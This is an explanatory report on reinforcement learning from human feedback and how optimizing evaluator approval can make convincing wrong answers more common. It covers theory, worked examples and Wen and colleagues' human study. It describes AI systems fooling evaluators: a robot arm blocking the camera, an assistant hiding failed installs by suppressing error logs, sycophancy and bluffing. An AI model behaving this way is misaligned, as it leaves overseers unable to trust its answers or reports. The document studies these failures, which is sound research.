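# Reinforcement learning from human approval and the making of convincing wrong answers

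## How models are trained on human approval, and how evaluator error is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it when people can recognise a good output, such as a clear explanation or a readable summary, but nobody can write down a formula for one. It became widely known through ChatGPT. Its weakness is that people reward what looks right to them, and on hard questions a wrong answer can look right. Training may therefore make people approve of a model's answers more without making the answers more correct, and the remaining errors may become harder to spot.

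RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it between instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the result. Developers still use human judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

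### From verdicts to training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to modern neural networks, working with simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning, which improves a system by trial and error against a score, can need thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to grade all of it would be too expensive. The researchers instead asked people to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour, trained a second model to predict those judgments, and used it to score the rest. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds.

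For language models, later work mostly follows the version of the method described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the first stage, about 40 contractors supplied example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next came the comparisons. For some 33,000 further prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model: a language model whose last layer they had replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The number has meaning only through a formula that links it to people's choices. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted probability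 that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can fix only the differences between scores. No score marks the point at which answers become true. A contractor given two wrong answers to the same question still ranks one above the other, and the reward model learns to score the more appealing one higher.

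In the last stage, the model being trained, called the policy, generates answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so the reward model's scores were the only measure of answer quality.

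The policy does not chase the score freely. The usual objective is

average reward − τ × KL(policy, reference),

where the reference is normally the model as it stood after the imitation stage, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved away from the reference's, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far enough will find outputs that score well for bad reasons. Some recent training runs leave the penalty out, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Even where developers keep it, it charges for distance whatever the direction: a shift towards better answers and an equally large shift towards better-looking ones cost the same.

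Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. That removes one source of error, but the policy still learns which answers are good from the people who compared them.

### Correctness, approval and training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for three quantities. Much confusion comes from treating a rise in one as a rise in another.

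Correctness, or R*, is whether the output is right. Researchers determine it with gold labels (answers that careful, unhurried people have agreed on) or, for a computer program, with a full set of tests. The developer wants correct outputs, but checking every one is usually too expensive.

Human approval, R-human, is whether an evaluator with limited time judges the output correct. It serves as a proxy for correctness because it is practical to collect, but it also reflects the evaluator's weaknesses. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

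The training reward, R-train, is the automatic score that the policy is trained to maximize. It stands in for human approval because training needs far more judgments than people can supply. A reward model fitted to people's choices reproduces the errors in those choices and adds prediction errors of its own.

In the InstructGPT work, a reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice would have. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. These figures measure agreement rather than correctness, and two contractors who miss the same error still agree. Well over half of the InstructGPT prompts also asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where often no single answer is correct.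 When helpfulness and truthfulness conflicted during training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness, and they reversed that order only for the final evaluation.

The two gaps need different fixes. When a policy starts to exploit quirks of the reward model, developers can show people its latest outputs, collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering feedback during training kept their systems from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But this only brings the training reward back in line with approval. If the evaluators cannot see a certain kind of error, new comparisons from the same evaluators will not reveal it. The 2017 method allowed for human mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Collecting more comparisons averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones, which the reward model cannot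 distinguish from preferences.

Approval and correctness can also rise together. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the prompt contained everything the answer needed, such as summarizing a supplied text. Contractors can check answers to these tasks against the source. Both figures may still be too low, because contractors also did the marking and could have missed some made-up information.

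### The robot arm and Christiano's warning

The gap between approval and correctness appeared in the first year of the modern method. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of its work on robots and Atari games, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators judged it through a camera. The robot learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so it looked to the evaluators as if it was holding the object. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. They commented more generally that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct".

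Training reinforced the robot's hovering in front of the object because evaluators approved of it. No one had designed the robot to deceive, and this explanation doesn't require it to have had any representation of the evaluators. The problem was easy to fix because the researchers could find out that the robot wasn't holding anything and knew which missing cue had misled the evaluators, which is not always the case.

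Two years later, in *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) asked what happens when that kind of discovery gets harder. He contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the goals people actually have. His most relevant example, which he credits to Wei Dai, is the difference between persuading someone and helping them work out what is true. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work, because a vote is quick to observe. There is no such signal for whether Bob has been helped to decide if he *should* vote for Alice, so trial and error can't show which approaches work. Christiano expects machine learning, which is trial and error on an enormous scale, to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal.

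Christiano grants that people will cope for a while by noticing failures and improving the measures, as with the white lines. But *What failure looks like* predicts that this repair work will itself become too complex for unaided human reasoning, and that people will then hand it to systems that also optimize something easy to measure. The essay includes no experiment to support this forecast about whole societies. Its narrower premise, that optimizing people's verdicts can make the verdicts less reliable, is testable, but testing it requires a way to score the evaluators' accuracy.

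### Scoring the evaluator

Suppose that an evaluator judges 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 wrong. The numbers are invented.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| All answers | 65 | 35 | 100 |

If a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them correct, and an evaluator accepts 45 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, correctness is 50% and human approval is 65%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, which is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The evaluation error rate is the share of all answers that the evaluator misjudges. The evaluator accepted 20 wrong answers and rejected 5 correct ones, so this rate is 25%. An evaluator who tossed a coin would average 50% on both error rates.

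The verification gap is the difference between what is correct and what an evaluator can tell is correct with the time and skill available. It has no standard formula. Subtracting the correctness rate from the approval rate gives 15 points here, which understates the gap because the five correct answers wrongly rejected cancel out five of the 20 wrong answers accepted. The total of 25 misjudged answers is a better measure. Developers should worry most about the 20 accepted errors, because the model is rewarded for them.

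Suppose training changes the policy so that it still gets 50 answers right, but the evaluator now accepts 30 of the 50 wrong ones, up from 20, and treats the right ones as before. Approval rises from 65% to 75%, the false positive rate from 40% to 60%, and the error rate from 25% to 35%. A developer who tracked only approval would record a ten-point improvement. Wen and colleagues reported this pattern with real evaluators on reading questions and programming tasks, though an audit of the study's code has since put the result in doubt.

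Both error measures are needed because the evaluation error rate depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. The evaluator in the table accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 70 of 100 answers are wrong, this evaluator's error rate rises from 25% to 31% and the false positive rate stays at 40%, although the evaluator has not become any worse.

It has a weakness of its own when the aim is to compare a model before and after training. The two versions may fail on different questions, and errors on some questions are harder to catch than on others. Wen and colleagues therefore counted false positives only on questions that both versions got wrong. (Their printed formulas for the two error measures show the training reward where the wording calls for the human verdict, apparently a slip.)

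### Who counts as a non-expert

Discussions of this problem often refer to "non-expert" evaluators. Some evaluators are untrained, like the 2017 contractors, who worked from a description of one or two sentences. But when catching errors, an expert who lacks the time or material to check an answer is in the same position as a non-expert.

Wen and colleagues recruited computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience to evaluate programs, and gave them ten minutes for each. For the reading questions, they recruited native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per question about a passage averaging 5,000 tokens. A passage of that length is roughly 3,700 words and takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace, so even these capable readers could not read all of it. The gold labels for the same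 questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The gap between approval and correctness was therefore due in large part to the evaluators' time limit.

Evaluators who lack source material are affected in the same way as those who lack time. A doctor who grades a summary of a patient's record without seeing the record can judge little beyond whether the summary is plausible. Ouyang and colleagues describe a milder case, in which their contractors had not written the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted from the text alone.

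### Convincing errors, sycophancy and honest mistakes

In this report, a convincing error is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts as right, whatever caused the error.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy as affirming a stance that the user has stated or implied, even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. Their formal measure counts only agreement with false stances. It excludes what they call competency failures, the errors a model makes even when the user has signalled no opinion. An honest mistake in the everyday sense is a competency failure, because it comes from a lack of knowledge or skill and nothing has shaped it to win approval.

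A wrong answer can be a simple mistake, sycophancy, or a convincing error. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. If the model answers 398, it has made a simple mistake that anyone with a calculator will catch. If the user writes "I get 398, is that right?" and the model agrees, the answer is sycophantic. It is a convincing error if the model, uninfluenced by the user's opinion, sets out a tidy calculation over several lines with one wrong digit and a hurried reader accepts it.

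The categories overlap. An honest mistake can convince by accident, and a flattering answer often convinces the person it flatters. The important question for RLHF is whether training raises the share of wrong answers that convince. Wen and colleagues coined "U-Sophistry" for misleading behaviour that arises from ordinary training without the developers intending it, and "I-Sophistry" for misleading behaviour that researchers bring about on purpose, for instance by instructing a model to deceive. Whether a model in some sense knows that its answer is wrong is a separate and harder question. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure honesty, which would mean comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the correct output. They had no way to infer such a belief, so they measured whether the model's statements were true.

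## Why optimizing approval can favour convincing errors: the theory

Training on approval can make convincing errors more common without anyone intending it. This happens if a model sometimes gives wrong answers that evaluators accept and those answers earn more reward than its other answers, because training favours answers with high reward. Shapira and colleagues formalised this reasoning in a theorem that gives the direction and size of the change. They developed it to explain sycophancy, but it holds for any trait an answer can have.

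### How training reweights a model's answers

The starting point is the usual training objective, average reward minus a price for moving away from the starting model. Shapira and colleagues write the price as 1/β, so their β is the inverse of the τ used earlier, and a large β means strong optimization. They assume that training succeeds completely and reaches the best possible policy for every prompt. That policy gives an answer y with probability

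π_β(y) = π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where π_base(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model and r(y) is its reward. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The exponential follows from the KL penalty. For any policy π, the objective equals

(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(π, π_β).

Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it is zero when π is π_β, so no other policy can do better. With β = 2, if one answer scores one point more than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. If it scores two points more, the factor is about 55.

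Now let g be 1 for answers that have some trait and 0 for the rest. Theorem 1 gives the change in the trait's frequency:

frequency after − frequency before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. The new frequency is the average of g × e^(βr) over those answers, divided by Z. Subtracting the old frequency gives a fraction whose numerator is the covariance of g and e^(βr). A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when answers that have it have a higher average weight, e^(βr), than answers that don't. Everything on the right-hand side concerns the starting model and the reward, so a developer could in principle estimate the change before training.

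For a trait that a share p of the starting answers have, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average weight e^(βr) among answers with the trait and m₀ the average among answers without it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the answers have the trait, and it is zero when none or all of them do. Reweighting cannot create an answer that the starting model never gives. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model which is sure of the facts, whatever the user believes, has almost no sycophancy to amplify.

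Rarity gives little protection under strong optimization, though. Suppose 1% of answers before training contain a certain error and score three points higher than all the others. At β = 2, each gets 403 times the weight of any other answer, and together they make up 80% of answers after training.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the trait spreads if answers with it have a higher mean reward than answers without it. At larger values of β, comparing means can give the wrong prediction, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose half of the answers have the trait and score 1, while 99% of the others score 0 and 1% score 5. Answers with the trait have the higher mean score, and at β = 0.5 the trait's frequency rises from 50% to about 60%. At β = 2, the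 few answers that score 5 get so much weight that the trait's frequency drops to about 3%. In the same way, a few very persuasive errors can come to dominate a model's answers even when its reward favours right answers on average.

Developers can also apply a reward model without further training, by sampling N answers and returning the one with the highest score. For this "best-of-N" method the change is

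N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. This formula describes the selection exactly, provided that no two answers tie for the top score, whereas the one for training describes an ideal end point. The two methods behave alike in practice too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the best reference ("gold") reward grows with the number of comparisons in the same pattern under best-of-N and under exponential reweighting.

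### Where the tilt in the reward comes from

Optimization amplifies a bias already in the reward. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues trace this bias to comparisons between an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. For each pair, they convert the probability that evaluators prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds, then average over all pairs. If the reward model's formula fits the evaluators' choices perfectly, this average equals the difference in mean reward between the agreeing and correcting answers.

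Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average than corrections. Suppose that 80% of them beat a correction 75% of the time, and that the other 20%, which are perhaps grossly wrong, beat it only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 60% of all comparisons. But their average log-odds are 0.8 × 1.10 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.04, so weak optimization would make the model very slightly less sycophantic. Knowing which kind of answer people prefer more often is thus not enough to predict the effect of training.

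To measure how often reward models favour agreement with a wrong answer, the researchers took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N selection made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

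### Two worked cases

Shapira and colleagues apply their theorem to agreement with false beliefs. This report extends it to wrong but convincing answers, using invented numbers. Suppose β is 2 and the reward is 1 for an answer that convinces the evaluator and 0 otherwise. A convincing answer, right or wrong, then has 7.4 times the weight of an unconvincing one.

Suppose the evaluator recognises every right answer but misses some errors. Of the starting model's answers, 30% are right and convincing, 20% are wrong and convincing, and 50% are visibly wrong. Multiplying these shares by their weights, about 7.4 for convincing answers and 1 for visibly wrong ones, gives 2.22, 1.48 and 0.50, which add up to about 4.2. Dividing each result by this total gives the shares after training, when 53% of answers are right and convincing, 35% are wrong and convincing, and 12% are visibly wrong.

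Suppose instead that the evaluator cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Half of the answers are right whatever the model does, and before training, 40% convince the evaluator, independently of whether they are right. Training raises the convincing share to 83% but leaves the share of right answers unchanged.

| | Evaluator misses some errors: before → after | Evaluator cannot tell: before → after |
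|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 30% → 53% | 50% → 50% |
| Human approval | 50% → 88% | 40% → 83% |
| Convincing errors, as a share of all answers | 20% → 35% | 20% → 42% |
| False positive rate | 29% → 75% | 40% → 83% |
| Evaluation error rate | 20% → 35% | 50% → 50% |

The false positive rate rises steeply under both evaluators, even though one model has become much more accurate, because the rate depends only on the rewards for wrong answers relative to each other. If right answers in the left-hand case receive a reward of 2 and the other rewards stay the same, training yields 89% right answers, 8% convincing errors and 3% visible errors. Convincing errors are then rarer than before training, but the false positive rate is still 75%.

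A higher false positive rate alone therefore does not show that training failed, because training may only have removed visible errors faster than hidden ones. In this model, comparing only questions that both versions got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, does not solve the problem, because the wrong answers to those questions have still shifted towards the convincing kind. Judging the training also requires knowing how correctness and the number of convincing errors among all answers changed.

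The evaluation error rate can mislead in the opposite way. In the right-hand case it stays at 50% because the evaluator accepts more wrong answers but rejects fewer correct ones, and the two changes are equal in size.

In the left-hand case, 60% of the answers that look right are right, both before and after training, because a reward of 0 or 1 makes every convincing answer more likely by the same factor. Relying on one of these answers is therefore as risky as before. But users now get an obvious warning only 12% of the time, down from half.

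### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers evaluators who are competent but lack information, such as a user who reads a log of what an AI assistant did on a computer. In the paper's model, the evaluator sees the log, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the assistant's work by its expected true value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as judgments of the events themselves. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns the value the evaluator perceives and produces the policy whose behaviour looks best to the evaluator.

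Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's mistakes into overestimation and underestimation. On average,

perceived value − true value = overestimation − underestimation.

If no policy both looks best and is best, the policy that looks best has a higher perceived value and a lower true value than the policy that is best. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the policy that looks best, so that policy must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

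The researchers call an increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation" when it comes with a higher perceived value. They call a decrease in underestimation "overjustification" when it comes with a lower true value, because the policy then gives up too much true value to make its good work visible. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that the policy that looks best shows at least one of these failings, assuming that the same events always produce the same observations. "Deceptive" refers only to the false belief and the higher perceived value that comes with it, and the definition doesn't require the model to intend anything.

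In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing only the drivers is worth 1. Installing CUDA as well is worth 11, while trying to install it and visibly failing is worth −4. The assistant can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off. A failure hidden this way is worth −4 − r, where r measures how much the evaluator dislikes concealment.

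If the log reports the drivers and is silent about CUDA, the assistant may have stopped, or it may have failed and hidden the error. An evaluator who puts the probability of a hidden failure at q values the silent log at

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−4 − r) = 1 − q(5 + r).

A silent log scores higher than the −4 of a visible failure whenever q, the evaluator's probability that the log hides a failure, is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 5, the threshold is 50%. An evaluator who puts that probability at 30% gives the silent log −2, although a hidden failure's true value is −9. A successful installation looks the same with or without error messages switched off, so switching them off doesn't lower the assistant's score when the installation succeeds, and RLHF selects the policy that does it.

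A more suspicious evaluator removes this incentive but can create another. Suppose the CUDA installation is so likely to fail that the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. An evaluator with 60% suspicion scores this honest stop at −5, lower than a visible failure. RLHF then selects a policy that attempts the CUDA installation anyway, with full logging. This behaviour is called overjustification. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the learned behaviour in this example switched exactly where the formulas predicted.

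Lang and colleagues tested a training method that accounts for what the evaluator cannot see. They tried it in four small cases, giving the algorithm full knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. It found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. Standard RLHF had failed in all four. In the remaining case, the assistant continued to hide errors. Successful installations produce the same log with and without error messages, so no comparison can reveal whether the evaluator values the two differently. Another remedy, which researchers have tried with simulated customers, is to ask for the verdict once the consequences are visible.

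The proof does not depend on why perceived and true value differ, so its conclusion also applies to evaluators who see everything but lack the time or skill to understand it, as long as training maximizes the value they perceive. Experiments can combine missing information with limited time or skill. The audit of the code from Wen and colleagues' study found that information was also missing in the training on reading questions.

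### When the theory predicts no harm

Convincing errors do not become more common if the starting model makes none, or if their average weight is no higher than that of its other answers. With a reward of only 0 or 1, the second condition fails whenever the evaluator accepts some errors and rejects some other answers. Meeting the second condition requires a reward that scores right answers clearly higher than convincing errors, as in the example where right answers scored 2.

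Correctness is easier to protect. Under a reward of 0 or 1, Theorem 1 implies that correctness on a question rises if the evaluator accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and falls if it accepts them less often. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites a matching result by Rad and colleagues for automatic checkers. An evaluator who is even slightly better than chance should therefore improve the model's accuracy, while also letting convincing errors become more common.

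Random mistakes are also fairly harmless, because they average out. Experiments on coding tasks suggest how small their effect is. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), corrupting up to 20% of the rewards changed the average result by less than one percentage point, and corrupting 30% lowered it by about two points, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses. The experiments did not establish that training withstands systematic mistakes, which are more harmful and are the kind that matters for convincing errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suspect that stressful working conditions may cause systematic mistakes among raters, but they have not yet tested the idea.

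Developers may also be able to reward honest work more than bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models to judge whether a program is correct. The verdict "correct" always earned a reward of b, without being checked. The verdict "buggy" earned r only if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed, which it did with probability p. On a buggy program, a bluff therefore earned b for certain, while an honest attempt earned pr on average. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that models would stay honest if pr was greater than b. Across seven conditions, which included logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with pr greater than b ended with the model bluffing almost all the time.

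A real check also helped by rewarding the models for getting better at honest attempts. On one logic task with pr set to 95% of b, all four runs with a checker lost much of their honesty and then recovered. Four runs that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, all collapsed into bluffing. The collapsed models still distinguished true from false internally, since a simple classifier fitted to the model's activations before training could tell the two kinds of puzzle apart.

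These experiments also show a limit of the covariance theorem. It treats each prompt separately, but in a real network, training on one prompt changes the answers to others. On code, when pr was only slightly above b, learning to call correct programs "correct" also made the models say this of buggy ones, and honesty fell almost to zero before it began to recover. When pr was three times b, the effect reversed, and two code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

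Spillover of this kind may reduce correctness even when the checker accepts every right answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides accepted answers into correct ones and "hacked" ones, which are wrong but pass the check. If the share of hacked answers grows by five percentage points while the share of accepted answers grows by three, the share of correct answers must have fallen by two. Ideal reweighting rules this out because it boosts all accepted answers on a prompt equally, but actual training may not follow this ideal. The paper also proves that no method that uses only the training record can guarantee against the problem for every possible pattern of correct answers, so a guarantee requires outside information about which answers are right.

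Predictions from the starting model also become unreliable as training proceeds. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Wang and colleagues in which forecasts made before training correctly ranked the effects of controlled changes to a reward model for the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the ranking had reversed.

### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues use their theorem to derive a correction for sycophancy. They look for a policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does, and that otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would produce. Exactly one policy meets this description. Developers would reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where

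λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)).

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The penalty is zero if training without it would not increase sycophancy. Otherwise, it is just large enough to cancel the increase.

The same formula applies to convincing errors. In the case where the evaluator misses some errors, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 3.40, so λ is about 0.39. With this penalty, convincing errors stay at 20% of answers instead of rising to 35%, and 65% of answers are correct instead of 53%. The false positive rate still doubles, from 29% to 58%, because visible errors become rarer.

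It is hard to know when to apply the penalty. For sycophancy, developers need a detector for agreement and a way to tell which of the users' beliefs are false. Agreement can be subtle, as when an answer frames the facts selectively, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its flaws. For convincing errors, developers would need a detector that recognises wrong answers even when they look right, and if they had one they could simply reward correctness.

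The penalty also leaves the starting model's sycophancy in place, since it only prevents an increase. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation at scale, so the researchers propose a single value that holds sycophancy steady on average but may let it rise on particular prompts. They did not test their version of the penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It is still unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than cruder penalties do.

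## The experiment with human evaluators on reading questions and code

In work presented in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval misleads real people. They trained two small language models on scores meant to imitate human approval, then paid 45 evaluators to judge answers from before and after the training. In all three versions of the experiment, approval rose, correctness hardly changed, and evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers.

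In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report that the training code for the reading questions cut most of each passage from the policy's input and gave the reward models no passage text at all. They think this undermines the study's conclusions, but Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design. Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so the figures below are the ones Wen and colleagues published.

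### Why the study needed people

Earlier work had shown many policies exploiting their training reward, but usually in ways that anyone would notice. Wen and colleagues cite a summarization model that learned to score well on an automatic measure by writing barely readable summaries. Such summaries do little harm because people who see them reject them. Misleading evaluators whose judgments are not used in training is harder, because whatever the policy learns from the automatic score must also mislead those evaluators.

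Some earlier models had misled people, but these were cases of I-Sophistry, or intended sophistry, in which researchers deliberately make a model mislead. In a human trial by Sharma and colleagues, for instance, the prompt told the model to deceive. Wen and colleagues wanted to test a model that had been trained in the ordinary way, using real human evaluators.

### The two tasks

The reading questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Most of its passages are science fiction stories, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Freelance writers read each passage in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. One question is about a character's greatest fear, and the possible answers are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, and living forever.

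Untimed readers then supplied the gold labels, and Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority agreed on the answer and a majority found the question clear. They later gave 367 of the questions to new readers, also without a time limit, and the majority vote of three readers matched the gold label on 93.5% of them. When five people had only 45 seconds to skim for each answer, the majority was wrong on half of the questions.

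Wen and colleagues reduced the four options to two: the right answer and the wrong answer that the untimed readers had most often named as the best distractor. A random guess is therefore correct 50% of the time. The model chooses an option and writes an argument for it, and its answer counts as correct if the option is right, even if the argument is poor.

The programming problems come from APPS, a collection of difficult exercises in the style of coding competitions. In one, people queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles, each holding a single note of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The program must work out whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. Each problem has an average of 34 unit tests, which pair an input with the correct output, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. The queue can have up to 100,000 people, and a flawed program may pass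 an easy test with three people but fail on a longer queue.

### The models and their training rewards

For the reading questions, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters, to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 2,148 correct programs. These imitation-trained versions are the "before" models, which the researchers then trained by reinforcement learning with PPO to produce the "after" models.

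The reading model went through this last stage twice, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgments of answers and their arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for a study of debate between AI systems. These judges had no time limit. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, read replies from two models and choose the better one. The general version is closer to commercial practice because it uses preferences from ordinary users on all kinds of prompts.

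For programming, the researchers did not have enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate their evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The rule therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest unit tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. A test counted as simple if many of the starting model's programs passed it.

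To justify the rule, Wen and colleagues compared it with the verdicts that people later gave in the main study. The correlation was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Two evaluators' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63, and verdicts correlated with the program's actual correctness at 0.49. The rule therefore predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did, and better than actual correctness did.

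The programming experiment is only analogous to RLHF, because the training used no human judgments. The researchers saw that the evaluators rarely tested difficult inputs, and they built the same weakness into the reward by hand. The experiment can therefore show how a policy responds to such a reward, but not whether a reward model trained on the evaluators' verdicts would have learned the same weakness.

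### How people judged the answers

Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators. For the reading task, they hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, gave each ten practice arguments to judge, and kept 35. They dropped those with very low accuracy, especially people who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they hired 20 students and kept 10, after removing some who submitted what looked like ChatGPT's verdicts and others who wrote careless tests. The remaining evaluators were probably harder to mislead than typical crowd workers.

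The reading evaluators had three minutes and saw the passage, the question, both options, and the model's choice with its argument. The students evaluating code had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the program on them. The researchers disabled copying on the programming page to keep students from pasting the code into ChatGPT. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and no one saw the same question twice.

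Evaluators rated their confidence that the answer was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so a rating of 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection.

On the reading task, a right verdict earned $3 and any other verdict $1.50. Programming paid according to confidence as well:

| Programming verdict | Pay |
|---|---|
| Right, with 100% confidence | $9 |
| Right, with 75% confidence | $4 |
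| Unsure | $2 |
| Wrong, with 75% confidence | $2 |
| Wrong, with 100% confidence | $1 |

The payment scheme rewards overconfidence. A student with no idea whether a program works would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty either way, $3 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by saying they were unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities.

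For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions. The model versions before and after RLHF were both right on half of 200 questions and both wrong on the other half. On the remaining 50, only one version was right. Since this mix differs from what the models produce, the researchers reweighted the verdicts to calculate correctness, approval and the evaluation error rate. The false positive rate counts only the questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 per task.

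### The results

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming, two simplest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

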